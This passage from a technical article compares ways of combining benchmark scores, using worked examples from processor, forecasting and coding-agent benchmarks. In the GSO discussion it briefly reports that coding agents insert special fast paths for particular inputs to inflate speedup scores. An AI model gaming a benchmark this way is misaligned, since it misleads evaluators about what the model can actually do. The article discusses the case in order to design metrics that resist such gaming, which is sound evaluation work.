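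Averaging the log ratios and converting back to a ratio also gives the geometric mean. For positive numbers, the arithmetic mean is at least as large as the geometric mean, which is at least as large as the harmonic mean. All three are close when the numbers are close. Smith fixed one program's speed at 1 and varied the other's. With a second speed of 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33, but with a second speed of 1,000 they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. The choice of mean therefore matters most when a method's gains are very uneven.

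### Which changes count as equal

The three means differ in which changes they treat as equally large. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) illustrates this with two programs. Program A completes 1 instruction per tick of the processor's clock, and Program B completes 0.2, so it needs 5 ticks for each instruction.

| Change | Speed of A | Speed of B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
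|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| A becomes twice as fast | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| B becomes twice as fast | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A gains 0.2 instructions per tick | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| B saves half a tick per instruction | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Suppose program A runs at 1 instruction per tick and program B at 0.2. Equal proportional gains raise the geometric mean equally, so doubling the speed of either program raises it to 0.63. Equal absolute gains raise the arithmetic mean equally, so adding 0.2 instructions per tick to either program raises it to 0.70, although this doubles B's speed and makes A only 20% faster. Equal savings in ticks per instruction raise the harmonic mean equally, so saving half a tick per instruction on either program raises it to 0.36, although this doubles A's speed and makes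 B only 11% faster.

The means also differ in how much one very large gain raises them. Suppose two programs start at the same speed, and one becomes ten times faster while the other stays the same. The arithmetic mean of their speeds becomes 5.5 times as high, the geometric mean 3.2 times and the harmonic mean 1.8 times.

### When the baseline decides the winner

Suppose method X needs 10 seconds for one program and 20 for another, and method Y needs 20 and 10. Both need 30 seconds in total. With X as the baseline, the ratios of Y's times to X's are 2 and 0.5. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower than X. With Y as the baseline, X has the same ratios and looks 25% slower than Y.

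Inverting the ratios to get speedups doesn't help, because the speedups are also 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is again 1.25, which now means that each method is 25% faster than the other. The harmonic mean is 0.8 in every case, which is just as contradictory. Only the geometric mean is 1 whichever method is the baseline and whether or not the ratios are inverted.

Fleming and Wallace (1986) recommended the geometric mean for this problem in *How not to lie with statistics*. They concluded that the arithmetic mean of normalized results (results divided by a baseline's) is misleading.

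A short proof shows why the geometric mean is safe. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score of method *i* on instance *j*, and *b*ⱼ the baseline's score on that instance. Then

$$\sqrt[n]{\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{s_{ij}}{b_j}} = \frac{\sqrt[n]{\prod_{j} s_{ij}}}{\sqrt[n]{\prod_{j} b_j}}$$

The denominator on the right doesn't contain *i*, so it is the same for every method. Changing the baseline therefore multiplies every method's average by the same positive number, which changes neither their order nor the ratio between any two of them. The proof requires positive scores, and all methods must share one baseline and one set of instances.

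With the arithmetic mean, the ranking can depend on the baseline, as it does in the 1GC-7RC table. With the starting script as the baseline, Sonnet 4.6 has an average relative improvement of 29.3% and GPT 5.5 has 28.7%. With Kimi K2.6 as the baseline, GPT 5.5 has 4.1% and Sonnet 4.0%. The gaps are tiny, but the order reverses although neither agent's scores changed.

### Finishing a fixed set of jobs

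Smith agreed that the geometric mean is consistent but called it "consistently wrong", because it doesn't follow the time the programs take. Smith's example of Computers 1 and 3 also includes a Computer 2, and each of the two programs performs 100 million arithmetic operations. The means below are of speeds in millions of operations per second.

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
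| Time for program 1 | 1 s | 10 s | 20 s |
| Time for program 2 | 1,000 s | 100 s | 20 s |
| Total time | 1,001 s | 110 s | 40 s |
| Arithmetic mean speed | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

By arithmetic mean, Computer 1 is the fastest by a factor of about ten. By geometric mean, it ties with Computer 2, although it takes nine times as long to finish both programs. Only the harmonic mean matches the total times, with Computer 3 at 25 times the speed of Computer 1. It matches because the harmonic mean of the speeds is the total work divided by the total time. If each of *n* programs has *F* operations and program *j* takes time *T*ⱼ, its speed is *F*/*T*ⱼ, and this mean is *nF* divided by the sum of the times.

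Smith also recalculated an example from Fleming and Wallace's article, where one program makes up 60% of the work and another 40%. Processor Y is the slowest of three by weighted average time, at 38 against 28 and 32, but the fastest by weighted geometric mean. To fix the baseline problem, Smith recommends adding up the times before dividing by the baseline's total. In the example with methods X and Y, this gives 30/30, a tie.

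The same reasoning works for speedups, but only with weights. If program *j* takes time *B*ⱼ before the change and *T*ⱼ after it, its speedup is *B*ⱼ/*T*ⱼ. A harmonic mean that weights each program by its share of the old running time is

$$\left(\sum_j \frac{B_j}{\sum_k B_k}\cdot\frac{T_j}{B_j}\right)^{-1} = \frac{\sum_j B_j}{\sum_j T_j}$$

The right-hand side is the speedup of the whole set of jobs. John's *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* gives an example of how far the unweighted means can be from it. Five programs take 2,000 seconds on an old system and 1,800 on a new one, an overall speedup of 1.11×. The individual speedups are 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25, with an arithmetic mean of 1.81, a geometric mean of 1.52 and a harmonic mean of 1.32. All three means are too high because they give every program equal weight, although the fourth program, which became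 slower, takes half of the old system's time.

John shows that the arithmetic mean also gives 1.11× if the weights are the shares of time on the new system, so the weights matter more than the choice between these two means. The unweighted harmonic mean is correct when every program takes equally long on the old system, and the unweighted arithmetic mean is correct when every program takes equally long on the new one. The arithmetic mean of speeds is also correct for a computer that spends half of each day on one kind of job and half on another. John finds no use for the geometric mean here because running times add, while the geometric mean suits quantities that multiply, such as the gains of successive stages in an amplifier.

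Touati (2009), in *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques*, rejects all three plain means for a set of speedups. In Touati's example, a program that took 3 seconds now takes 1, and a program that took an hour now takes 3,428 seconds. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of the two speedups are 2.03, 1.77 and 1.56, but the user saves 174 seconds out of 3,603, or 4.8%. Touati's alternative is an "overall performance gain factor":

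$$G = 1 - \frac{\sum_j W_j T'_j}{\sum_j W_j T_j}$$

In this formula, *T* is the old time, *T′* the new time and *W* a weight for each program. With equal weights, *G* is the share of total time saved, and Touati agrees with Smith. Touati also allows weights in proportion to running time, but that choice is hard to defend because the formula already contains the times in seconds, so a program that runs ten times as long would count a hundred times as much.

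Touati's case against the harmonic mean is weaker than the case against the other two. Touati argues that the harmonic mean has the same faults as the arithmetic mean, because the reciprocal of a speedup is also a kind of speedup. That is true of the unweighted harmonic mean, but when weighted by the old running times, the harmonic mean in this example is 1.051, exactly the speedup of the two jobs together.

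### Scoring a suite with no natural weights

Smith, John and Touati all address a user who has a definite list of jobs and wants to finish them sooner. Many benchmark suites aren't lists of jobs. SPEC CPU, a standard set of programs for comparing processors, includes one program that takes 503 seconds on a certain server and another that takes 113. Nematallah points out that nobody considers the first program 4.5 times as important. The running times depend on how much input the benchmark's designers chose. A 10% gain on either program should therefore count the same, as it does in the geometric mean.

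Eeckhout's 2024 letter *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup* recommends the harmonic mean instead of the geometric mean. Nematallah objects that this is right only for someone who cares about the absolute reduction in running time, as if the programs ran one after another. They disagree more about whether a benchmark suite represents a workload than about the arithmetic.

Nematallah also separates two uses of a mean. One is to estimate a central value, as when a researcher repeats the same measurement to cancel out random errors. For this, the right mean depends on how the data are distributed: arithmetic for a normal distribution and geometric for a log-normal one, in which the logarithms are normally distributed. The other use is to score methods so that the better one gets the better number. For this, the distribution is irrelevant, and Nematallah suggests calling the result a "geometric score" to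 avoid confusion. The procedure for choosing a score is:

1. Decide which quantity matters, and whether equal absolute changes or equal proportional changes in it should count the same.
2. Find a quantity to measure that is related to it.
3. If proportional changes matter, take the geometric mean of the measurements.
4. If absolute changes matter, take the arithmetic mean when the measurement is directly proportional to the quantity that matters, and the harmonic mean when it is inversely proportional.
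5. For the arithmetic and harmonic means, weight each program by whatever links the two quantities, such as its number of operations.

The geometric mean of log-normal data estimates the median, the value that half of the cases exceed. Someone who will run a method on many new programs and pay by the hour needs the arithmetic mean time, which is higher than the median for such data. A reader who treats a suite as a sample of future work therefore still has to choose between estimating the typical gain and estimating the total bill.

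The procedure can also be applied to accuracy, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. The number of right answers is directly proportional to accuracy, so if that number is what matters, Nematallah's fourth step leads to the arithmetic mean, weighted by the number of questions. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) re-ranks leaderboards for language models with geometric and harmonic means, partly because the harmonic mean suits rates. But the unweighted harmonic mean would be correct here only if a model had the same number of right answers on every task.

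One of their headline results also comes from adding two tests, not from changing the mean as they claim. On SuperGLUE, the human baseline moves from third place to first under both the geometric and harmonic means. However, the leaderboard averages eight tasks, while their recalculation also includes two diagnostic tests. A plain arithmetic mean of all ten columns also puts humans first, with 89.4 against 88.3 for the best model.

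Some researchers think the choice of mean makes little practical difference. Nematallah attributes this view to a 2006 article by Citron, Hurani and Gnadrey, *The Harmonic or Geometric Mean: Does It Really Matter?*, and tests it on the SPEC results of more than 9,000 machines. The machines' arithmetic and harmonic means correlate strongly. But one Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server whose harmonic mean is 19% higher. So the choice of mean hardly affects the overall results, but it can affect which of two similar machines someone buys. Readers often can't check its effect, because most papers at MICRO 2023, a leading conference on processor design, didn't state which mean they used.

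### A thousandfold gain and a tenfold loss

The strongest practical argument against the geometric mean comes from tests in which a single gain can be enormous. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measures whether coding agents can speed up real software, using 102 tasks from 10 code bases. Each task has several timed tests, so Shetty and colleagues have to combine the speedups into one number before deciding whether an agent has succeeded.

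Suppose an agent makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower, giving speedups of 1000 and 0.1. The geometric mean is the square root of 100, or 10, which looks excellent. The harmonic mean is 0.2, a fivefold slowdown. Shetty and colleagues found that agents do insert special fast paths for particular inputs, which could inflate a geometric mean. They therefore chose the harmonic mean, because slowdowns lower it sharply and very large gains barely raise it.

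They also considered a "risk-adjusted" geometric mean, which lowers the score when the speedups vary a lot, but rejected it because it would penalize big wins too. For example, with speedups of 1 and 1000 and the penalty's adjustable strength set to 1, the formula gives 0.08. That is the score of an agent that made the software 12 times slower, even though this agent slowed nothing down.

The harmonic mean does not reliably reveal losses either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerate Bench* that speedups of 0.75 and 1000 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5, although the first test now takes a third longer. With more tests, larger losses can go unnoticed. If one of ten tests becomes five times slower and the other nine become 1,000 times faster, the harmonic mean is still about 2. Liu and colleagues recommend a separate rule for anyone who wants to forbid slowdowns.

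The overall speedup in Shetty and colleagues' example depends on the tests' original running times. If both tests originally take one second, the total rises from 2 seconds to about 10, so the harmonic mean of 0.2 is right. If the improved test originally takes 1,000 seconds and the other takes one, the total falls from 1,001 seconds to 11, and the software is 91 times faster. The unweighted harmonic mean assumes equal original times. That assumption suits Shetty and colleagues, who wanted GSO to flag regressions whatever the test's length, better than it would suit a user with a long-running job.

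### Two winners on one benchmark

The two means give different winners among real systems on Accelerate Bench, a set of 32 scientific programs such as simulations of molecules and air flow. An agent has eight hours to make each program faster, and a hidden test then checks the program's output and measures its running time. Liu and colleagues compared 16 agents, running each agent once per program.

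The paper's main score is the share of the original running time that the agent saves, averaged over the 32 programs. A program that becomes twice as fast scores 50%, and one that fails the correctness check or becomes no faster scores zero. The paper also reports the geometric mean speedup, which counts both kinds of failure as 1×, the speed of the original program. The table adds the harmonic mean speedup, calculated from the savings.

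| Agent | Mean runtime saved | Geometric mean speedup | Harmonic mean speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83× | 3.07× |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94× | 2.46× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42× | 1.97× |

Sonnet leads on savings and Opus on the geometric mean. The harmonic mean agrees with the savings, and Liu and colleagues show that it always must. If *s* is a program's speedup, with failures and slowdowns set to 1, then the new running time is 1/*s* of the old one and the saving is *r* = 1 − 1/*s*. The average of 1/*s* is therefore one minus the average saving, and the harmonic mean is the reciprocal of that average:

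$$\text{HM} = \frac{1}{1-\bar r}$$

For Sonnet, the harmonic mean is 1/(1 − 0.674), or 3.07. The mean saving gives the same information and is easier to read. It is the share of total time saved by someone who runs all 32 programs, whose original versions take equal time, and keeps the original whenever the agent fails.

Savings cannot exceed 100%, so very large speedups earn little extra credit. A tenfold speedup saves 90% and a hundredfold speedup saves 99%. The geometric mean of the speedups has no upper limit and gives equal credit for every doubling. Suppose one agent makes two programs twice as fast, for a mean saving of 50% and a geometric mean of 2×. A second agent fails to speed up one program but makes the other 100 times faster, for a mean saving of 49.5% and a geometric mean of 10×.

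Opus resembles the second agent to some extent. It made five programs at least ten times faster, one more than Sonnet, but it made only 27 of the 32 programs at least 1.25 times faster, while Sonnet reached that level on all of them. Three of Opus's five misses don't reflect its programming skill, because Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged those sessions as cybersecurity or biology content and stopped the runs. In normal use, Claude Code passes such requests to another Claude model, but the evaluation sent every request to Opus.

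Liu and colleagues count the three stopped runs as failures. On the other 29 programs, Opus saves an average of 65.6%. If Sonnet's results replaced the three failures, Opus would average 65.2%, so the failures account for about 5.8 of the 8.0 points that separate the two agents. Without the three programs, Opus's geometric mean would be about 4.54× instead of the published 3.94×. Opus leads on the geometric mean even with the three programs counted as 1×, because its large speedups on other programs make up for them.

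A laboratory that wants to reduce its computing bill should look at the savings, provided that it would spend roughly equal time on each program. The geometric mean is more useful for someone who wants to know by what factor an agent typically speeds a program up, and who cares about the difference between a tenfold and a hundredfold gain. Sonnet's lead on savings and Opus's lead on the geometric mean are both insecure. When Liu and colleagues randomly redrew the 32 programs many times, Sonnet's lead was between 0.0 and 17.3 points in 95% of the results. Opus's lead is only 3% and is based on one run per program.

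In an earlier version of the benchmark, with 12 agents, the ranking by harmonic mean changed with the baseline. Measured against the original programs, GPT-6 Astra had the highest harmonic mean speedup, 1.675×, and Tencent's Hy4-Preview was second with 1.574×. When Liu and colleagues instead used the best speedup that any agent achieved on each program as the reference, Hy4-Preview came first with 0.806 and GPT-6 Astra second with 0.790. Kimi K3 dropped from second-last to last, far behind the rest, because it failed on a program that another agent had made 89 times faster. The geometric mean gives the same ranking with either reference, as the proof requires.

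### Limiting extreme ratios

The geometric mean is sensitive to very small values, and a single zero makes the whole average zero. Forecasting benchmarks have to deal with this because errors on a very predictable series can be close to zero. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a model's results on 100 forecasting tasks with a "skill score". For each task, the model's error is divided by the error of a simple baseline that repeats the value from the previous season. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios, so a score of 0.2 means that the model's errors are typically 20% smaller than the baseline's.

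Before averaging, Shchur and colleagues clip every ratio, limiting it to the range from 0.01 to 100. If a model matches the baseline on 99 tasks and has a millionth of the baseline's error on the 100th, its skill score is 13% without clipping and 4.5% with it. An error of exactly zero on that task would make the unclipped score 100%.

Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that, with clipping, the ranking is independent of the baseline only while all ratios stay inside the range. If two models have errors of 0.002 and 0.008 and the baseline's error is 1, both ratios become 0.01 and the models tie. Against a baseline with an error of 0.02, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.4, and the first model is clearly better. The range is wide enough that ratios should seldom fall outside it with ordinary forecasts, but a benchmark with narrower limits would lose much of the geometric mean's main advantage.

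Liu and colleagues tested how much such limits matter by giving credit for each doubling of speed up to a cap. In the earlier version of their benchmark, two of the 32 programs account for 38% of the credit without a cap. With a cap at 4×, they account for 23%, about the same as their share of the runtime savings. GPT-6 Astra ranks first under every cap they tried, from 2× to 32×, and Hy4-Preview overtakes it only when there is no cap.

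A crashed run has no score to multiply, so a benchmark also needs a rule for failures. When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the baseline's error, which makes the ratio 1 and corresponds to the 1× in Accelerate Bench. This reasonably represents a user who falls back on the baseline, but a model whose forecasts are worse than the baseline's would score higher by crashing. Leaving out failed runs, as 1GC-7RC does, can be even more generous, since the average then covers only the runs that worked.

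### The coding-agent table again

The 1GC-7RC aggregate can be recalculated with all three means once each score is converted to a ratio for which higher is better. For accuracy, the ratio is the agent's score divided by the baseline's. For bits per byte and squared error, where lower is better, it is the baseline's score divided by the agent's. The table shows how far each mean of the seven ratios exceeds 1.

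| Agent | Published aggregate | Arithmetic mean of ratios | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 32.3% | 29.0% | 26.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 32.0% | 28.7% | 26.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 31.1% | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | 26.4% | 24.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 18.8% | 21.1% | 18.9% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 20.2% | 17.8% | 15.6% |

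All three means give the same order, which differs from the published one in two places: GPT 5.5 is ahead of Sonnet 4.6, and Qwen 3.6+ is ahead of Kimi K2.5. The choice of mean can't be the cause, because the arithmetic mean makes the same two swaps. They come from how the published formula treats metrics for which lower is better. It records savings, which can't exceed 100%, on two of the tasks and ratios on the other five. Sonnet's 35% saving in bits per byte, for example, becomes a 54% gain as a ratio (3.438/2.2325). Using savings shrinks the differences on language modelling, where GPT 5.5 beats Sonnet and Qwen 3.6+ beats Kimi K2.5.

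The geometric mean is the easiest of the three to check when comparing two agents, because the baseline cancels out. GPT 5.5's bits per byte are 6.1% lower than Sonnet's, and it has small leads on four other tasks. Sonnet is 2.6% better on image classification and 5.9% better on segmentation. Multiplying the seven ratios and taking the seventh root puts GPT 5.5 ahead by 0.25%, far too little to separate two agents whose scores vary by several percent between runs.

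The baseline no longer affects the order, but the choice of metric still can. Measuring language modelling by the probability of the correct next character instead of bits per byte raises Sonnet's gain from a factor of 1.54 to 2.3. The geometric means of the top four agents rise to 38.6%, 37.3%, 36.4% and 35.8%, but their order stays the same.

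## Ranks, win rates, medians and thresholds instead of a mean

All three means depend on the sizes of the gains, so a single extreme result can change them a lot. Ranks and win rates use only the order of the methods on each instance, medians use only the middle of the gains, and thresholds use only whether a gain is large enough. These aggregates limit the influence of extreme gains by discarding information.

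### Average rank and mean win rate

To get an average rank, we order the methods separately on each instance, give the best one rank 1, and average each method's ranks over the instances. Tied methods share the ranks they occupy. With *n* instances, the rank of method *i* on instance *j* and its average rank are

$$R_{ij} = 1 + \text{better}_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied}_{ij}, \qquad \text{AR}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_{ij}$$

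where "better" is the number of other methods that beat *i* on *j*, and "tied" is the number that tie with it.

Mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other methods that a method wins, averaged over the instances. Shchur and colleagues count a tie as half a win. The win rate is then the average rank on another scale. With *M* methods,

$$W_i = \frac{M - \text{AR}_i}{M - 1}$$

Mean win rate is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule from 1781 in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, treat the instances as voters, as Zhang and Hardt do, and note that the two methods produce the same ranking when no scores tie.

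Neither measure needs common units or a baseline, so we can apply both directly to the scores in the 1GC-7RC table.

| Agent | Language | Images | Segmentation | Graphs | Tabular | Forecasting | Text | Average rank | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 | 83% |
| GPT 5.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.57 | 57% |
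| Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3.86 | 52% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.71 | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5.86 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6.00 | 17% |

GPT 5.5 now ties with Opus 4.7, and Sonnet falls from second place to fourth. Sonnet's wide margin in segmentation counts only as a first place, and it ranks sixth on both graph learning and tabular prediction even though it trails the best agent by only 0.012 on the first and 0.009 on the second.

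Ranks ignore the size of margins. On text classification, GPT 5.5 beats the next agent by 0.0104, or about 79 of the 7,600 news articles, while Opus 4.7 beats Sonnet by 0.0001, or less than one article. Each margin counts as one rank. If Sonnet had classified three more articles correctly in an average run, it would have moved from fourth to second on that task and overtaken Opus 4.6 in the overall ranking, leaving GPT 5.5 alone in first place. Three articles is well within the variation between Sonnet's runs on the task, which have a standard deviation of about 18 articles.

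Ranks also give every instance the same weight, including those on which the methods hardly differ. Forecasting contributes 0.4% of Sonnet's published total but counts as much as image classification in the average rank. The agents' forecasting errors all lie between 0.376 and 0.390, and much of their order within that range is probably due to chance.

Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, describe a method that has a 90% chance of doing slightly worse than another and a 10% chance of doing much better. Many people would choose that method, but average rank strongly favours the other one.

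### How a third method can reverse the order of two others

A method's rank depends on every other method in the table. The following invented accuracies show what can happen as a result.

| Method | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Instance 5 | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 75 | 91 | 66 | 70 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| B | 78 | 71 | 87 | 68 | 72 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
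| C | 70 | 65 | 80 | 67 | 71 | – | 2.6 |

A beats B by four points on three instances and loses by two points on the other two, so A has the better average rank when only A and B are compared. Adding C gives B the better average rank, even though B beats C on every instance. C finishes last on the three instances that A wins, so the ranks of A and B don't change there. On the other two, C finishes between B and A, which pushes A down to third.

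The tie at the top of the 1GC-7RC ranking also depends on which other models are in the table. Removing Sonnet 4.6 puts GPT 5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7, 1.71 to 1.86, while removing Opus 4.6 instead puts Opus 4.7 ahead by the same two figures.

The difference in average rank between two methods depends on which other methods are in the comparison, a problem statisticians have known about since the 1960s. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, construct a case with 20 datasets in which method A scores 50 on the first ten and 80 on the rest, while B does the reverse. The two perform equally well overall. But when three more methods are added, B's average rank is 2.5 and A's is 4, and a common test on ranks finds the difference significant. They also compared two real classifiers on 54 datasets ten times, each time adding a different pair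 from five other classifiers. The same test found a significant difference between the original two in seven of the comparisons and none in the other three.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found ranking reversals among published methods for classifying time series, using results on 108 datasets. DrCIF overtook InceptionTime when they replaced another method in the comparison, the neural network ResNet, with a different classifier, although the scores of DrCIF and InceptionTime stayed the same.

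Authors can cause such a reversal without meaning to, because papers often include weaker variants of a new method to show which parts of it matter. Suppose that the new method and an existing rival each win on half of the instances, so both have an average rank of 1.5. Now add three weakened variants that always finish just behind the full method. The full method still comes second where the rival wins, but the rival drops to fifth where the full method wins, because the variants beat it too. The full method's average rank stays at 1.5, while the rival's becomes 3. Benavoli and colleagues warn of this case, and Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reproduced it with simulated variants. Of two strong classifiers, the one whose weakened version was in the table ranked higher.

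HELM, Stanford's suite for testing language models, originally ranked models by mean win rate because its tests use different metrics. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its 2025 edition, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, partly because win rates change with the set of models compared and are sensitive to small differences in scores.

Win rates are safer when they compare two methods at a time. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend a matrix in which each cell compares one pair of methods and depends only on those two. In the 1GC-7RC table, Opus 4.7 beats each of the other six agents on a majority of tasks, though it beats GPT 5.5 by only four tasks to three. Adding, removing or changing other agents would not affect that four-to-three result.

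However, pairwise results don't always produce a consistent ranking. If three methods rank A, B, C on one instance, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two instances to one. Condorcet described such cycles in elections in the eighteenth century. They don't matter to readers choosing between two methods, but they can make it impossible to rank a leaderboard by pairwise wins.

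### Medians and interquartile means

The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. For gains of −20%, 1%, 3%, 4%, 8%, 13%, 15% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is 14.3%, the median is 6% and the interquartile mean is 7%. Unlike ranks, the median and interquartile mean of gains over a fixed baseline don't depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

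The median is useful when some results may be wrong. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, asked language models to write kernels, the small programs that carry out basic computations on a graphics card. One kernel appeared to be 283 times as fast as the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but it had filled in only 0.3% of its output. The benchmark's correctness check had missed the error. The best model had verified speedups on 22 of 56 problems, with a median of 1.235×. If a false 283× had replaced a typical one of those 22 results, the arithmetic mean would have risen by almost 13 and the geometric mean by 28%. The median could have moved only as far as the next value in the sorted list.

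But that median describes only the problems on which the model succeeded. The model had no verified speedup on the other 34 of the 56 problems. If each of these counts as 1×, as it would for a user who keeps the original program, the median over all 56 problems is 1×, or no gain. A reported median, like a mean, therefore needs a statement of which problems it covers.

The median is insensitive to extreme values even when they are real results. In the example with eight gains, the 20% loss could become an 80% loss without changing the median or the interquartile mean. A method that does very badly on a few instances can look as good as one that never does.

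Both measures also work poorly with seven instances. The table below applies them to the relative improvements behind the published 1GC-7RC aggregate.

| Agent | Published mean | Median | Interquartile mean, exact quarters | Interquartile mean, one value dropped at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 30.2% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 21.6% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3% | 19.5% | 20.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.7% | 19.0% | 19.9% | 21.3% |
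| Opus 4.6 | 28.1% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | 12.9% | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.0% | 13.1% | 13.4% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 18.8% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 14.6% |

A quarter of seven is 1.75, so an exact interquartile mean drops one value at each end and gives the next one a quarter of its usual weight, which puts Sonnet first. Some software rounds down and drops only one value at each end, which puts Opus 4.7 first and Sonnet third. GPT 5.5, which ties for first on average rank, has the lowest median of the top four. These four differ by at most 1.4 points in each of the last three columns, so none of these rankings is very reliable. Researchers who study game-playing agents usually avoid the rounding problem by pooling the individual runs from all games before they trim.

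### Shares above a threshold

A threshold turns each result into a yes or a no. *KernelBench* (2025), the benchmark on which Agarwal and colleagues tested their models, uses one because some language models write a few correct kernels that are very fast, while others write many correct kernels that are slow. Its measure combines correctness and speed:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{correct}_i \text{ and } \text{speedup}_i > p\big)$$

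The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the result is the share of the *N* tasks on which the kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as PyTorch's. With *p* = 0, it is the share of correct kernels. A failed task stays in the denominator, which avoids the problem with Agarwal and colleagues' median. Adding another model to the table doesn't change the figure, because PyTorch is the fixed reference.

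The measure doesn't reflect how far a result is from the threshold. Suppose a model makes six of ten kernels 1.1 times as fast and the other four half as fast. Its fast₁ is 60%, but its geometric mean speedup is 0.80×. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a stricter version of the benchmark, therefore reports both measures. No model in it reaches a geometric mean of 1×, even though that mean covers only the problems the model solved correctly. The best, GPT-5.5, has 0.88×, so its kernels typically take about 14% longer than PyTorch's.

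Results above the threshold can differ just as widely. *AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 17 kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, with the existing kernel as the reference. Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 both made all 17 faster, so both have a fast₁ of 100%. At a threshold of 2×, Claude Code's share is 41% (seven kernels) and Codex's is 18% (three).

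The choice of threshold can decide a comparison. On Accelerate Bench, Sonnet 5.5 leads Opus 5.5 at a threshold of 1.25× and trails it at 10×. At a threshold of 2×, moving one program from 1.99× to 2.01× raises the score as much as moving it from 0.5× to 50×, while moving it from 1.01× to 1.99× doesn't change it. A single threshold makes sense when it has a practical meaning, such as the speedup at which replacing the old program becomes worthwhile. Otherwise, authors should report results at several thresholds, as *AscendGYM* does.

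### Performance profiles

A performance profile shows the result for every threshold at once. Dolan and Moré (2002) introduced it in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* to compare solvers, which are programs that find the best solution to a mathematical problem. Earlier work had classed solvers as "competitive" or "very competitive" by how close they came to the fastest time, and Dolan and Moré objected that the cutoffs were arbitrary.

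Their method first divides each solver's time on a problem by the best time that any solver achieved on it. If *t* is the time that solver *s* needs for problem *p*, the ratio is

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the solver was the fastest, and 3 means that it took three times as long as the fastest. The profile is the share of the *n* problems on which the ratio is at most τ:

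$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{p : r_{p,s} \le \tau\}\big|$$

Plotting this share against τ gives a rising curve for each solver. Schaus works through an example with six problems and three solvers in the course slides *Benchmarking Optimization*.

| Problem | Time A | Time B | Time C | Ratio A | Ratio B | Ratio C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
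| 3 | 40 | 45 | 35 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 55 | 40 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 20 | 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

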